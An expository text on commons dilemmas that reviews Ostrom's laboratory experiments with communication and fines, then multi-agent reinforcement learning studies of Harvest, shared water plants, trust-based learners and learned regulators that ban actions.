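| 35 | 70 | 35 | 9.26 |

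A single owner bears the whole fall in returns and chooses the optimum. As the number of players grows, each bears a smaller share of the damage, and the total approaches 72 tokens. At 72, the commons pays exactly 5 cents per token, no more than the other market, so it might as well not exist. The best possible gain is still 324 cents, so the ratio grows without limit, roughly as n/4. (Economists use the same equation for firms that choose how much to sell, which a later section takes up.)

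This ratio counts only what players gain over the outside market. If it included their full earnings, the same loss of 196 cents would look smaller. Eight players with 10 tokens each could earn 724 cents a round but earn only 528 at the selfish equilibrium, a ratio of 1.37. With 25 tokens each, the ratio is 1.17. Traffic researchers face the same choice when they decide how much unavoidable driving to include.

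The experiment is a mild test of Hardin's argument in one respect, because overuse in one round does not reduce the returns in the next. Players can waste the commons but cannot destroy it, so the yields measure welfare but not whether a resource would survive.

### What silent players did

In the baseline sessions, players could not communicate. After each round they learned the group's total but not who had invested what. They played 20 to 30 rounds and knew that the session would last no more than two hours. In theory, repeating the game does not help. In the last round, players have no later rounds to consider, so everyone invests 8 tokens. Nothing done in the round before can change that, so everyone invests 8 then too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

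With 10 tokens each, silent groups earned 37 per cent of the maximum net gain, close to the predicted 40 per cent. With 25 tokens each, they earned −3 per cent, so they would have earned slightly more by leaving the commons alone. The theory predicts the same total of 64 tokens in both cases, so it does not explain the difference.

Individual choices also fit the theory badly. Players rarely invested the predicted 8 tokens. They put in more until returns dropped sharply, cut back, and put in more again once returns recovered. These swings reduce earnings. A group that alternates between 40 and 88 tokens averages the equilibrium total of 64, but it gains 320 cents in one round and loses 352 in the next, an average of −5 per cent of the maximum. Groups with 10 tokens per player are partly protected because they cannot invest more than 80 in total. The poor result with 25 tokens could therefore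 come largely from overreaction, much like that of the drivers who all switch roads on the same day.

Simulations support this reading. Deadman et al., in *Simulating Common Pool Resource Management Experiments*, replaced the eight people with programmed agents. Each agent had up to sixteen simple strategies, such as "invest one token more if returns rose last time, and one fewer if they fell". It followed one at a time, tracked how its other strategies would have done, and switched at intervals to the one with the best record. In one set of runs with 10 tokens and no communication, the group's yield fluctuated between about −11 and 92 per cent of the maximum. The range was wider with 25 tokens. Ostrom reports that, in earlier runs by Deadman, agents averaged close to the equilibrium with 10 tokens and close to zero with 25, as people did.

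The match is less impressive because the researchers took some of the strategies from interviews with people who had played the game. Results also changed with the mix of strategies. But agents with no spite or unusual greed did worse than the selfish equilibrium just by adjusting through trial and error while seven others did the same.

### What talking changed

In the communication sessions, groups played ten silent rounds and then learned that they could talk before every later round. They left their terminals, sat facing one another, and went back to decide in private. They still saw only the group's total, so anyone could promise to invest 4 tokens and then invest 10 without being identified.

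Game theorists call promises that nobody can enforce "cheap talk" and expect them to be useless in a social dilemma, because a selfish player will promise restraint in the hope that others believe it, and then invest more. Such talk does help when both sides want to keep the agreement, as when two users of identical links agree to take one each.

The players did far better than that. Groups with 10 tokens each earned close to 100 per cent of the maximum and broke their agreements in only 19 of 368 decisions. Groups with 25 tokens each earned 62 per cent on average, with large differences between sessions, and broke their agreements in 13 per cent of decisions.

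Part of the gain may have come from working out the best total together. This can't be the whole explanation, because a player who knows the best total is still tempted to invest more than agreed. If all eight agree on a total of 36 tokens, or 4.5 each on average, a player with 10 tokens who invests them all gains another 36 cents that round. People kept their promises anyway, and were indignant when the total showed that somebody had not. In one discussion a player complained that "some scumbucket is investing more than we agreed upon". In many cases a remark like that was enough to make the offender return to the agreement, although nobody knew who it was.

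Ostrom attributes the weaker result with 25 tokens to a greater temptation to defect. This fits the computed earnings, since the best breach is then about 20 tokens and gains 62 cents instead of 36. But the experimenters paid out only half of the computed earnings in the 25-token sessions, which reduces the cash gain to 31 cents. The damage clearly differs, because one such breach costs the group about 2 per cent of the maximum with 10 tokens and about 19 per cent with 25. The larger endowment therefore makes an agreement much more fragile, even if people are no more inclined to break it.

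### What fines added, and what they cost

Players in all the sanctioning sessions had 25 tokens, the condition in which agreements had been weakest. The computer now showed each player's investment, and after ten rounds players could fine one another. Fines ranged from 10 to 80 cents, depending on the session, and a player had to pay a fee of 5 to 20 cents to impose one. A selfish player would never do this, because the punisher pays the fee alone while everyone shares the benefit of better behaviour.

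People fined each other often, especially when imposing a fine cost little relative to the harm it did. They mostly fined heavy investors, but some players who had been fined apparently took revenge on light investors, whom they suspected of fining them.

The table shows the results for groups with 25 tokens each. It gives yields from the commons as percentages of the maximum net gain, before and after subtracting all fees and fines.

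| Condition | Yield before punishment costs | Yield after punishment costs | Broken agreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| No communication | −3 | −3 | none to break |
| Repeated discussion | 62 | 62 | 13% |
| Imposed fines, no discussion | 39 | gain wiped out | none to break |
| One discussion, then imposed fines | 85 | 69 | not given |
| Group discussed fines but adopted none | 56 | 56 | 42% |
| Group chose its own fines | 93 | not given | 4% |

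When players could fine one another but not talk, they used the commons better, but punishing one another cost them the whole gain. When they could also talk once beforehand, they achieved a yield of 85 per cent, or 69 after costs. This is only 7 points above repeated discussion without fines, although the groups with fines had talked just once.

The figures after costs count both fees and fines as money lost to the group, as they were in the experiment. A real community could instead put its fines into a common fund, as a city can return toll revenue to drivers. The fees would still be a cost, but the fines would only move money between members. The community's result would then fall between the two columns, as long as the chance of a refund did not change how people used fines.

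Ostrom and colleagues also included a single discussion without sanctions in the 1992 experiments. The closest figure in the 1999 review is the 56 per cent earned by two groups that discussed whether to have fines and went without them. The match is imperfect because these groups had also failed to agree on a covenant. They broke 42 per cent of whatever understandings they had.

The last row comes from an experiment in which six groups who had already played the baseline and sanctioning games met to decide whether they wanted fines, how large the fines should be and how much everyone should invest. Four groups adopted fines of between 10 cents and a dollar, and earned 93 per cent of the maximum before costs. The costs were probably low, since with eight players a 4 per cent rate of broken agreements means about one breach every three rounds.

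The evidence that discussion and fines work better together than separately is much stronger than the evidence that people obey rules better when they choose them. The groups decided for themselves whether to adopt fines, and those that managed to agree may have been more cooperative from the start. Six groups is also a very small sample. The self-governing groups earned only 8 points more than groups that discussed once and then received fines from the experimenter, and they had more experience of the game.

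A later experiment also found that communication mattered more than penalties, according to the news release *Communication trumps penalties in new study of social-ecological systems* (2010). Researchers at Arizona State and Indiana, including Ostrom, had participants steer figures around a screen to collect tokens instead of typing in an investment.

### The same game with language models

Hugo Dante has repeated the experiment with language models in place of people. In the abstract of his dissertation, *Behavior in Silico*, he claims to reproduce the central results of the 1992 article. He also describes a second set of experiments that varies the models, prompts, bargaining rules and property rights, and adds uncertainty and hostile agents. These variations matter because a result from one model and one prompt could easily disappear with a different model or prompt.

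To match the human results closely, agents would have to do more than succeed with fines. They would have to overuse the commons when they cannot communicate, raise their yield considerably through discussion alone, and, with fines but no discussion, lose about as much to punishment costs as they gain in yield. Checking the last result requires the agents' yields both before and after punishment costs.

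Two other studies give reasons to doubt that language models generally behave like human subjects. Both used public goods games, in which players can pay into a shared pot that benefits everyone, and selfish players pay nothing. People usually start out fairly generous but contribute less over time. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) found this decline in only one of twelve models. A simple programmed rule that cooperates as long as others do reproduced it, with contributions falling from 48 to 7 per cent of its endowment. In the prisoner's dilemma, each model either cooperated far more than people do or never cooperated.

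*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) added a stage in which agents could pay to punish one another after seeing the contributions. Punishment did not increase cooperation at any model size tested. This does not necessarily conflict with Dante's claim. Fines without discussion gave people no net benefit in the commons game either, and the agents may likewise need to reach an agreement that punishment can then enforce.

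Even a close match would be ambiguous, because the human experiments are famous and a language model may have read about them in training. An agent that restrains itself after a discussion could be responding to the discussion or copying the human behavior it read about. Changing the numbers in the formula and removing the familiar wording would help distinguish these explanations.

### Is it still anarchy if people can talk?

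Like the two farms at the well, players who exchange promises are still under anarchy as long as nobody enforces the promises, and scolding a player does not change that. Fines do change it, even if players decide when to use them, because the experimenter's computer deducts the money and the person fined cannot refuse to pay or retaliate against it. The groups that chose their own fines made their own rules, but they relied on an enforcer that Hobbes's natural condition lacks.

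The yield under anarchy in this game therefore depends on how many tokens players have and whether they can talk. With 25 tokens each, it was −3 per cent among silent players and 62 per cent among players who could talk before every round. With 10 tokens, the figures were 37 and nearly 100. The selfish equilibrium is 40 per cent in all four cases. This was close to the actual yield only for silent players with 10 tokens, and even they did not individually behave as the equilibrium predicts. In her Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States*, Ostrom accordingly limits the finding of overuse to people who are isolated and anonymous.

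How much credit a rule deserves depends on the baseline. Suppose an authority could, at no cost, hold a group of players with 25 tokens each to a total of exactly 36 tokens. This quota would raise the yield by 103 percentage points compared with players who can't talk, but by 38 points compared with players who can. If players who can talk had only 10 tokens each, the quota would add almost nothing.

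## Learning agents that harvest a shared orchard

Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, put learning programs into a game much like Ostrom's later experiment with figures on a screen, but with apples instead of tokens. The game, now called Harvest or Commons Harvest, has become a standard test of what selfish learners do to a common-pool resource. The programs cannot talk, so they cannot make the promises that helped people so much.

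### Apples, eyes and a beam

The orchard is a grid of squares. An agent that steps onto an apple collects it and earns a reward of 1. At every step, an empty apple square may grow a new apple. The chance is 10 per cent if at least five apples stand within two squares, 5 per cent if there are three or four, 1 per cent if there are one or two, and zero if there are none. An area that agents strip bare therefore stays bare until the orchard resets at the end of the episode, which lasts about 1,000 steps.

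Suppose five apples form a plus sign, far from any others, so that each is within two squares of the other four. The patch's output depends on how many apples the agents leave unpicked.

| Apples left standing | Chance of regrowth per empty square | New apples per 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5% | 5 |
| 3 | 5% | 10 |
| 2 | 1% | 3 |
| 1 | 1% | 4 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

An agent with the patch to itself would collect about 100 apples in an episode if it always left three, but only 5 if it stripped the patch at once.

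Sharing the patch changes the calculation. The agents value a reward one step away at 0.99 of an immediate one, which makes a steady harvest of 10 apples per 100 steps worth about 10 apples now. Grabbing the last three apples is worth 3, so a sole owner should leave them. If n agents split the harvest equally, each one's share is worth 10/n, and with four or more agents any of them would do better to grab the three. (This ignores the time it takes to walk to another patch.)

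Each agent sees only a window 21 squares wide that extends 20 squares ahead. It sees itself as blue and every other agent as red, so it cannot tell which one stripped a patch. It can step in four directions, turn left or right, stand still, or fire a "time-out beam" five squares wide. A hit removes a rival from the game for 25 steps. Unlike the laboratory fines, a hit does not directly reduce either agent's reward, but the shooter spends time aiming and the target cannot harvest while it is out.

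The agents learn independently by deep Q-learning. This is the method of the Q-learning commuters in the road experiments, except that a small neural network estimates how good each action is, because the possible views are too many to list. After each step, the agent adjusts its network to bring its estimate for the action it took closer to

r + 0.99 · max Q(o′, b),

where r is the reward it just received and max Q(o′, b) is its estimate for the best action b in the new view o′. News of a future loss can travel back to the action that caused it this way, but only one step at a time.

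### Efficiency, equality, sustainability and peace

Perolat and colleagues track the group with four measures. For one episode with N agents and T steps, where agent i collects Rᵢ apples at an average time of tᵢ, they are:

- Efficiency: U = (ΣRᵢ) / T
- Equality: E = 1 − ΣᵢΣⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| / (2N · ΣRᵢ)
- Sustainability: S = (Σtᵢ) / N
- Peace: P = (NT − steps that agents spend in time-out) / T

Suppose two agents play for 1,000 steps. One collects 60 apples, at step 500 on average. The other collects 20, at step 400 on average, and spends 100 steps in time-out after four hits. Efficiency is then 0.08 apples per step. Equality, which is 1 minus the Gini coefficient, is 0.75. Sustainability, the mean of the two agents' average collection times, is 450. Peace, the average number of agents in play, is 1.9. *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?* (Caftory, Zemach and colleagues, 2026)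 also divides peace by N, the number of agents, giving a share of 95 per cent here.

The name "sustainability" is misleading because the metric measures when agents harvest, not what they leave behind. A steady harvest scores about 500, and one that ends by step 200 scores about 100. Agents that held back for most of the episode and then stripped the orchard would score higher than steady harvesters. *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a faster version of this and similar games, instead counts the apples left on the map.

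### Learning to ruin the orchard

A single agent on a small map learned to harvest almost perfectly without exhausting the apples. This shows that an agent can learn restraint with this method when no other agents can take the apples it leaves.

Groups on a larger map went through three phases. The first, which Perolat and colleagues call *naïvety*, lasted about 900 episodes. The agents wandered, at first completely at random, and took the apples they came across. They soon stopped firing the beam because it gained them nothing. Apples stayed plentiful, and efficiency was close to its peak.

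In the *tragedy* phase that followed, the agents became too good at harvesting. Each headed straight for the densest apples, and together they emptied the orchard about halfway through the episode. At the low point, they collected less than half as many apples as when they moved at random. One agent slowing down would not have helped, because the others would have eaten what it left. Random moves had protected the orchard, much as random experimenting slightly raised the two farms' income at the well. The designers reduced the share of random moves from 100 to 10 per cent over training, so the timing of the collapse probably depended on that schedule as well as on what the agents had learned.

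From about episode 1,500, in the *maturity* phase, efficiency and sustainability recovered and ended slightly above their starting levels, while peace fell steadily. The agents had learned that when apples are scarce, removing a rival leaves more for the shooter, and they later shot rivals when apples were less scarce too. Every hit also takes a harvester out of the orchard for a while. If a shot lands once every five steps, five agents are out of play at any time, and the apples have to support only the rest.

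Caftory and colleagues describe the mature agents as adopting more sustainable harvesting strategies that balance immediate reward against preservation, but *Gossip Agents* (2026) attributes the recovery to the exclusion of competitors rather than to voluntary restraint. Perolat and colleagues' 2017 results favour exclusion. When they disabled the beam, the final level of sustainability was considerably lower and agents often exhausted the apples before the end.

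However, the recovery may not be a general feature of the game. Dougherty, Greenberg and Kwiatkowski built their own version at AI Safety Camp and trained groups of ten agents with and without a beam. The beam raised total reward, as in 2017, but lowered sustainability. They then gave each agent a public reputation score, hoping that agents would learn to target the greedy. The score fell when an agent took isolated apples or, in another version, when it shot another agent. Reputation slightly reduced the shooting but had a negligible effect on rewards, sustainability and equality.

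### Owning a corner of the orchard

An agent with sole access to a patch has good reason to look after it. To see whether agents would claim patches for themselves, Perolat and colleagues gave the beam to only one of twelve agents. The armed agent learned to guard a small territory and kept its apples healthy. The other eleven roamed the rest of the map, stripped it of apples, and earned less.

The researchers then armed all twelve agents and varied the walls. Three of the four maps had the same apples in the same places, and the fourth had one region where apples stood closer together and so grew faster.

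| Map | Inequality | Advantage of the best early learner |
|---|---|---|
| One entrance to each region | higher | faded in time |
| One entrance to each region, one region richer | higher | persisted |
| Three entrances to each region | lower | none |
| No inner walls | lower | none |

Where an entrance was easy to guard, the first agent to learn how to keep others out could take most of the apples for a long time. The others eventually caught up if all regions were equally good, but never did if one region was richer. All the agents started with the same learning method and weapon, so the inequality did not reflect any difference in ability or equipment.

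The agents also excluded each other more than was good for the group. Perolat and colleagues compared two ready-made policies, one that fires the beam and one that does not, and plotted the average return to each against the number of agents using it. This plot is called a *Schelling diagram*, after the economist Thomas Schelling. Late in training, an agent earned more by firing no matter what the others did, so the equilibrium was for everyone to fire. The average return was highest when seven agents did not fire. Moderate exclusion saved apples, but the agents had no reason to stop there.

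This is a form of private order. Nobody outside the game assigns territories, and an agent owns a patch only as long as it can keep shooting intruders. The outcome still counts as anarchy because no rule specifies whom the agents may shoot or for what reason. Efficiency and sustainability were higher than in the tragedy phase, peace was lower, and equality depended on the walls. The result also depends heavily on the designers' decisions that a shot would always hit an agent in its path and that no agent could be removed for more than 25 steps at a time.

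### Bad incentives or bad learners?

Agents may strip an orchard because their incentives are selfish or because their learning method is weak, and the two causes need different remedies. One way to tell them apart is to keep the learning method but give every agent the whole group's reward, so that no agent gains by taking an apple at the group's expense. If results then improve greatly, the method can learn restraint and the selfish rewards were preventing it.

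Guo and colleagues ran this comparison on three maps with seven agents. Each agent learned independently using PPO, a widely used method that adjusts a policy in small steps. The figures are average returns.

| Map | Own reward | Group reward |
|---|---|---|
| Open | 67 | 420 |
| Two rooms, one entrance each | 71 | 338 |
| Two rooms, two entrances each | 69 | 342 |

Group rewards raised returns about five- or sixfold, which is strong evidence that incentives caused most of the loss. The left-hand column also gives more reason to doubt how general the 2017 recovery is. These agents had beams and rooms they could defend, but the selfish ones did hardly better with walls than without, and left fewer than two apples on the map on average. The learning method, number of agents and regrowth rates all differed from 2017, so it is hard to say why no private order emerged.

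The rooms limited the damage from a single greedy agent. On the open map, one greedy agent among restrained ones severely reduced everyone else's returns by taking the last apple in patch after patch. With two rooms, it took more than one greedy agent to cause that much harm, because a lone agent that had emptied one room still had to find the entrance to the other.

Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) tested both explanations in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*. They first made learning easier by training one agent alone and then adding others one at a time. Groups of two to four conserved the apples in all five runs, but groups of five to seven collapsed. The agents had already learned to conserve and stopped as the group grew, so ignorance is an unlikely explanation.

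The seven agents then shared their rewards. Each kept a fraction s of its own and divided the rest equally among the other six. At s = 0.33, the group collected 295 apples on average, with large differences between runs. At s = 0.29, it collected 540 and every run recovered. An agent at that level values its own apple about two and a half times as much as another agent's, so agents can remain fairly selfish and still conserve the orchard.

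Part of the loss did come from learning. Even with rewards fully shared, seven agents collected less than one agent alone. They would all have been better off if six had stood in an empty corner while the seventh harvested, but they never learned to do this.

In *Externality Mushrooms*, another game in the same study, the poor result was by contrast a failure of learning rather than a social dilemma. Five agents choose between red mushrooms, which give a reward of 1 to the eater, and green ones, which give a reward of 2 divided among all five. Eating a mushroom makes more of the same colour grow, so an agent that eats green ones benefits when others eat the new ones. Eating green ones was therefore in each agent's own interest, but selfish PPO learners ate almost only red ones because the benefit came many steps later. Adding agents one at a time helped, but sharing rewards did not.

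These tests are more informative when sharing rewards helps than when it doesn't. Under shared rewards, each agent is also rewarded for what the others do, which makes it harder to tell which of its own actions increased its reward. Sharing could therefore fail to help even if bad incentives are part of the problem. A more direct check is to freeze all agents but one and train that one for much longer on its own reward. If it finds a policy that gets more reward, the group had not reached an equilibrium. If that policy is also more restrained, weak learning was part of the problem.

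Researchers also disagree about what kind of incentive problem the orchard presents. In the Schelling diagram of Willis and colleagues, a greedy policy earns more reward than a restrained one, no matter how many others hold back. In Guo and colleagues' diagram, an agent does better by being greedy if some others are greedy, but by holding back if everyone else does. Mutual restraint is then an equilibrium, and the agents mainly need a way to reach it, like the two users who each take one of two identical links. Both diagrams compare only two sets of trained policies, one restrained and one greedy, and a different pair could give a different answer.

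*OpenSocialJax* (2026) reports that current frontier models still exhaust the apples in every trial of an open-ended version of the game. That finding alone does not show whether incentives or poor learning cause the depletion.

### Four valves on one tank

*A game-theoretic analysis of networked system control for common-pool resource management* (Pretorius, Makkink and colleagues, 2020) studies a simpler resource, for which the need for restraint is easy to calculate. Four agents each control a valve on a shared water plant and earn reward for the water they deliver. The plant starts with 0.5 units of water. At each step, c units flow in and each open valve takes out 0.025 units. The episode lasts 1,000 steps unless the plant runs dry first.

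With all valves open, the agents take 0.1 units per step. To keep the plant going indefinitely, they must keep their valves closed for a fraction 1 − c/0.1 of the time, where c is the inflow per step. This fraction ranges from zero at the highest inflow tested (c = 0.1) to 70 per cent at the lowest (c = 0.03). If nobody holds back at the lowest inflow, the plant is empty within eight steps and each agent has delivered about 0.2 units, compared with the 7.6 or so that each could deliver with perfect restraint.

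The researchers trained seven kinds of learner at seven rates of inflow and measured restraint as the share of time with the valve closed. One kind learned independently. Three shared local information with their neighbours, such as what they saw and did, and the last three also exchanged messages through a channel that was part of the training. The learning signal passes between agents through this channel, which links them more closely than cheap talk linked the members of the laboratory groups.

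When agents cared only about their own deliveries, most kinds that did not exchange messages showed very little restraint at any inflow. In the main experiments, agents also gave a weight of 0.1 to their neighbours' rewards, and they generally held back more as water became scarcer. But at the lowest inflow, the independent learners and two of the kinds that shared only local information held back less than they had at the next lowest. Pretorius and colleagues describe this as the tragedy of the commons. Weak learning could also explain it, since agents whose episodes end after a few steps have little chance to learn what restraint would achieve.

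The learners with messages also showed less restraint than the others when water was scarce. The researchers suggest this could be a sign of better coordination, since agents that coordinate can draw closer to the limit without emptying the plant. Low restraint may therefore indicate either success or failure, and one could tell which from the amount of water delivered and the length of the episodes at each inflow.

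The researchers also drew Schelling diagrams at an inflow of 0.055. With the small weight on neighbours' rewards, six of the seven kinds of learner faced a social dilemma. The exception was NeurComm, which uses messages; for its agents, restraint was best both individually and as a group. The independent learners had two equilibria, one with two restrained agents and two greedy ones, and a better one in which all four were restrained. Some of the payoffs in these diagrams came from samples with no variation, so the differences between similar learners may not be reliable.

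### Learners with a built-in sense of trust

Sharing rewards changes what agents want. Chen, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *In Trust We Survive*, left each agent's reward alone and changed how it learns. In their method, Emergent Trust Learning, an agent keeps a number T between −1 and 1 that stands for its trust in its surroundings. After each step, it adds

αs − βd + γ(T̄ − T),

where s measures how favourable the latest outcome was, d measures harm or unfairness, T̄ is a long-run average of trust, and α, β and γ are fixed weights. When trust is high and conditions are stable, the agent mostly sticks to what has worked. When trust fluctuates, it experiments more. The agents exchange no messages and do not need to recognise each other.

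The researchers tested the method in a grid world where a harvested square yields little or nothing for a while. They compared it with the same learner without trust and averaged the results over 30 runs. Agents with trust clashed less often over squares, left fewer squares in recovery, and left more of the resource at the end of each episode. The paper plots these effects as curves but gives no figures for their size.

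None of the three metrics measures the agents' welfare. Agents would clash less, leave fewer squares in recovery and leave more behind just by harvesting less. Chen and colleagues state that the agents' individual returns remained competitive, but do not plot returns for this experiment, so it is better evidence that trust protected the resource than that trust made the agents better off.

In their second, more demanding test, a platform with four units of food descends through a tower with one agent on each of four floors. Each agent may take up to two units, and after every round the agents move to new floors at random. An agent's reward is the food it eats, or −1 if it starves. Ordinary Q-learning and another standard method never achieved stable cooperation, while agents with trust had a success rate above 90 per cent.

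The rewards were the same for all methods, and the payoffs suggest that the ordinary learners had not failed to see their own interest. If everyone takes one unit, each agent eats one per round. A single greedy agent among three restrained ones eats two units on any of the top three floors and one on the bottom floor, an average of 1.75. Greed therefore earns an agent more food, at least until the others react, and the trust rule may work by steering agents away from a greedy strategy that a better learner would find.

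Placing one ordinary selfish learner permanently among three agents with trust would test this. If the selfish learner ate more than the others and they kept cooperating, they would be accepting exploitation. If their trust collapsed, the method would have the same weakness that Shah and Marden found in rules that work only when everybody follows them. Chen and colleagues included persistent defectors in a prisoner's dilemma tournament, where agents with trust lost some early rounds and then cooperated less. In the tower, they forced all four agents to take two units each for 200 episodes and then let them learn. The success rate rose back above 90 per cent after about 3,000 episodes, but no agent was still being forced to be greedy during the recovery.

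## Regulators that learn to forbid, sanction or tax

Sharing rewards and learning to trust both change the agents. The operator of a trading platform or a road network usually can't do this, because other people build the agents. The operator can instead leave the agents selfish and add another learner that sets the rules. Researchers have built regulators of this kind that can forbid actions, fine agents for their actions, or tax what agents earn.

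### One round under a learning regulator

The regulator built by Oesterle, Bartelt and colleagues, in *Self-Learning Governance of Black-Box Multi-Agent Systems*, can only forbid. It doesn't know the agents' goals or strategies, and it can neither pay nor fine them. A round has five steps:

1. Each agent observes its own part of the environment, and the regulator observes all of it.
2. For each agent, the regulator combines the full state with what that agent sees and returns a list of allowed actions. The list always contains at least one action.
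3. Each agent chooses an action from its list.
4. The environment changes, the agents collect their rewards, and the regulator receives a separate reward for how well the whole system has done.
5. The agents and the regulator all adjust their policies.

Agents that see the same thing in the same round get the same list. The agents are part of the regulator's environment, so a standard reinforcement learning method can train the regulator. It also has the usual problem of independent learners, because the agents are still changing their behaviour while it learns.

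These bans are hard restrictions, like the lock that stops a farm's pump after one load. Oesterle and colleagues prefer them to fines because a fine only works if losing money affects the agent's choices, and a regulator can't know how much it affects those of a stranger's program. A ban works without that knowledge, but the regulator needs physical control over what agents can do. A digital platform has this control because it can refuse a message.

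The *degree of restriction* measures how much a regulator forbids. For one agent it is

1 − (number of allowed actions / number of all actions),

and for the group it is the average over all agents. If one agent may use two of ten actions and another may use six, their degrees are 80 and 40 per cent, and the average is 60. Since every agent must have at least one action left, the maximum is 90 per cent with ten actions and 67 per cent with three.

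The measure counts actions whether or not any agent wanted to take them. If an agent has ten possible actions and would never have chosen nine of them, banning those nine scores 90 per cent but has no effect on what the agent does.

### Diplomats who must play the same card

Oesterle and colleagues tested the regulator on a game they call the dining diplomats' problem. Diplomats sit in a circle, and each plays one of several cards in every round. They see only their own last card and those of their two neighbours. A diplomat earns 1 if these three cards match and 0 otherwise, while the system scores 1 only if every card on the table is the same.

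The researchers compared three systems. The ungoverned diplomats learned from their local reward and had no regulator. The governed diplomats also learned from their local reward, but had a regulator that learned from the system's score. In the third system, called "fully controlled", the regulator and the diplomats all learned from the system's score. All learners used PPO, and each system had ten runs of 5 million steps at each of four sizes.

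The table shows the share of rounds in which all cards matched, mostly in words because the paper plots the scores and gives few numbers. The second column gives the chance of a full match if every diplomat picks a card at random.

| Diplomats, cards | Chance of a random match | Ungoverned | "Fully controlled" | Governed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 3 | 1 in 81 | good | almost perfect | almost perfect |
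| 10, 5 | 1 in 2 million | weaker | good | good |
| 15, 7 | 1 in 680 billion | zero | about half the governed score | best of the three |
| 20, 10 | 1 in 10¹⁹ | zero | zero | above 15–20% in four of ten runs |

In the largest game, the successful regulators forbade about half the cards. They had no instruction to leave the diplomats any choice. When the researchers added a penalty for each ban, the regulators dropped nearly all their bans early in training. In many of these runs they never earned any reward, even in small games.

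The ungoverned diplomats have a coordination problem, not a social dilemma. If everyone plays the same card, each diplomat gets the highest possible reward and nobody gains by switching. But there are also bad equilibria. Suppose ten diplomats sit in five pairs, and each pair plays a different card from the pairs beside it. Every diplomat's two neighbours then play different cards from each other, so no diplomat can match both. All ten earn nothing, and none can improve by changing alone. The price of anarchy is therefore infinite, although the price of stability is 1.

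### Why partial restriction beat full control

A regulator that can forbid any set of cards can forbid all but one. The rule "everyone always plays card 1" would score 100 per cent at every size, so ideal full control can't do worse than partial restriction. The experiment instead compares what different regulators learned in 5 million steps.

The regulator has difficulty learning from its own reward, which is zero until every card matches. With 15 diplomats playing at random, a full match would happen about once in 680 billion rounds. Diplomats receive their local rewards far more often. Three random cards match in one round out of 49 when there are seven cards to choose from, and in one out of 100 when there are ten. Diplomats who learn from this reward form patches of matching cards, which makes a full match much more likely and gives the regulator a reward to learn from.

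Bans can help the diplomats in turn. If a regulator bans the same five of ten cards for everyone, the chance that three random cards match rises from 1 in 100 to 1 in 25. The regulator knows which tables are good but not how to reach them, while the diplomats know how to match their neighbours but can't see the rest of the table.

However, "full control" is a misleading name for the third system. Its regulator often allowed several cards and restricted the diplomats about as much as the regulator in the governed system did. The two systems differed by design only in the diplomats' reward, which was local in one and all-or-nothing in the other. Comparing them gives good evidence that agents with frequent feedback are easier to regulate, but little evidence on whether freedom is better than control. An experiment could test that by giving the diplomats the local reward in both systems and forcing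 one regulator to allow a single card. It could also reward the regulator for every local match, which would probably make full control much easier to learn.

The comparison between the governed and ungoverned systems is cleaner because the diplomats have the same reward in both. But the regulator adds information as well as power, since it sees the whole table and the diplomats can learn something about the table from its bans. A regulator that only *recommended* a card might do just as well, because a diplomat who expects the neighbours to follow the recommendation has reason to follow it too. The experiment didn't test this, so it can't show how much of the gain comes from the bans being compulsory.

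### What if agents disobey, or the regulator sees less?

Oesterle and colleagues assume that no agent ever takes a forbidden action. Without this assumption, even rare violations could sharply lower the system's score. Under a perfect rule, if each of 20 diplomats independently played a wrong card in one round out of 100, all cards would match in only 82 per cent of rounds. If each did so in five rounds out of 100, all cards would match in only 36 per cent.

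The diplomats have little reason to disobey, though, because they also want to match. A farm with a lock on its pump, by contrast, could earn more by breaking the lock. The researchers acknowledge that the agents' and regulator's goals were strongly correlated in their experiments, and they leave conflicting goals to future work. Their result is therefore weak evidence about regulators that have to keep agents from doing something profitable.

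A platform can block forbidden actions in software, but its designer still has to decide what happens when an agent attempts one. *Self-Learning Restriction-Based Governance of Multi-Agent Systems* (Oesterle, 2024) describes software that raises an error by default. The designer can instead have the program substitute a random allowed action or the nearest allowed one.

The second assumption is that the regulator sees the entire state. The diplomats' game doesn't require this, because "always card 1" is a perfect rule even for a regulator that sees nothing. Seeing the state matters more when the best ban depends on it, as in road traffic.

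In one of Oesterle's experiments, a regulator learned which roads to close in a network with Braess's paradox. It observed the current delay on every road, and the drivers always took the quickest open route. Without a regulator, the average trip took about 17 time steps. The regulator learned to close the middle link, and the average fell to about 15, the best possible result for that network. Here the baseline really is ungoverned, and the drivers' selfish choices do cause the extra delay. The task was easier than the diplomats' game in that the drivers weren't learning and the regulator had only five roads to open or close.

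Oesterle then joined two such networks, so that the right closure depends on where people are going. The table gives average travel times for two streams of traffic.

| Roads closed | Most drivers go from 0 to 3 | Most drivers go from A to B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 25 |
| Middle link only | 15 | 26 |
| Middle link and one other road | 18 | 24 |

A regulator that can't tell which stream dominates might choose the wrong closure and make traffic slower than under anarchy.

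Even with a full view, a regulator has a lot to learn. With ten cards, there are 1,023 possible lists of allowed cards for each diplomat in each situation, and that number roughly doubles with each added card. Oesterle names this growth as a clear limitation of the method. The method also doesn't carry over easily to actions on a continuous scale, such as how much a firm produces.

### How removing options helps two firms

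Oesterle and Sharon (2023), in *Socially Optimal Non-discriminatory Restrictions for Continuous-Action Games*, work out bans for such cases. In their example, two firms each choose how many units to produce. The price is 120 minus total output, and every unit costs 12 to make. A firm that makes q units while its rival makes r earns

q(108 − q − r).

This profit is highest at q = 54 − r/2. If both firms respond this way, each makes 36 units and earns 1,296. Their combined profit would be highest if they made 54 units in total. Now suppose a regulator forbids either firm to make more than 27. Each would like to make 40.5 in response to its rival's 27, but the limit prevents this, so both make 27. Each then earns 1,458, which is 12.5 per cent more than without the limit.

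With two players, the formula from Ostrom's fishery gives the same figure, a price of anarchy of 9/8, or 1.125, so the ban removes the entire loss.

The cap forbids 75 per cent of the range from 0 to 108, but a much narrower ban achieves the same result.

| Rule | Output per firm | Profit per firm | Share of range forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 36 | 1,296 | 0% |
| Nothing above 27 | 27 | 1,458 | 75% |
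| Nothing between 27 and 54 | 27 | 1,458 | 25% |

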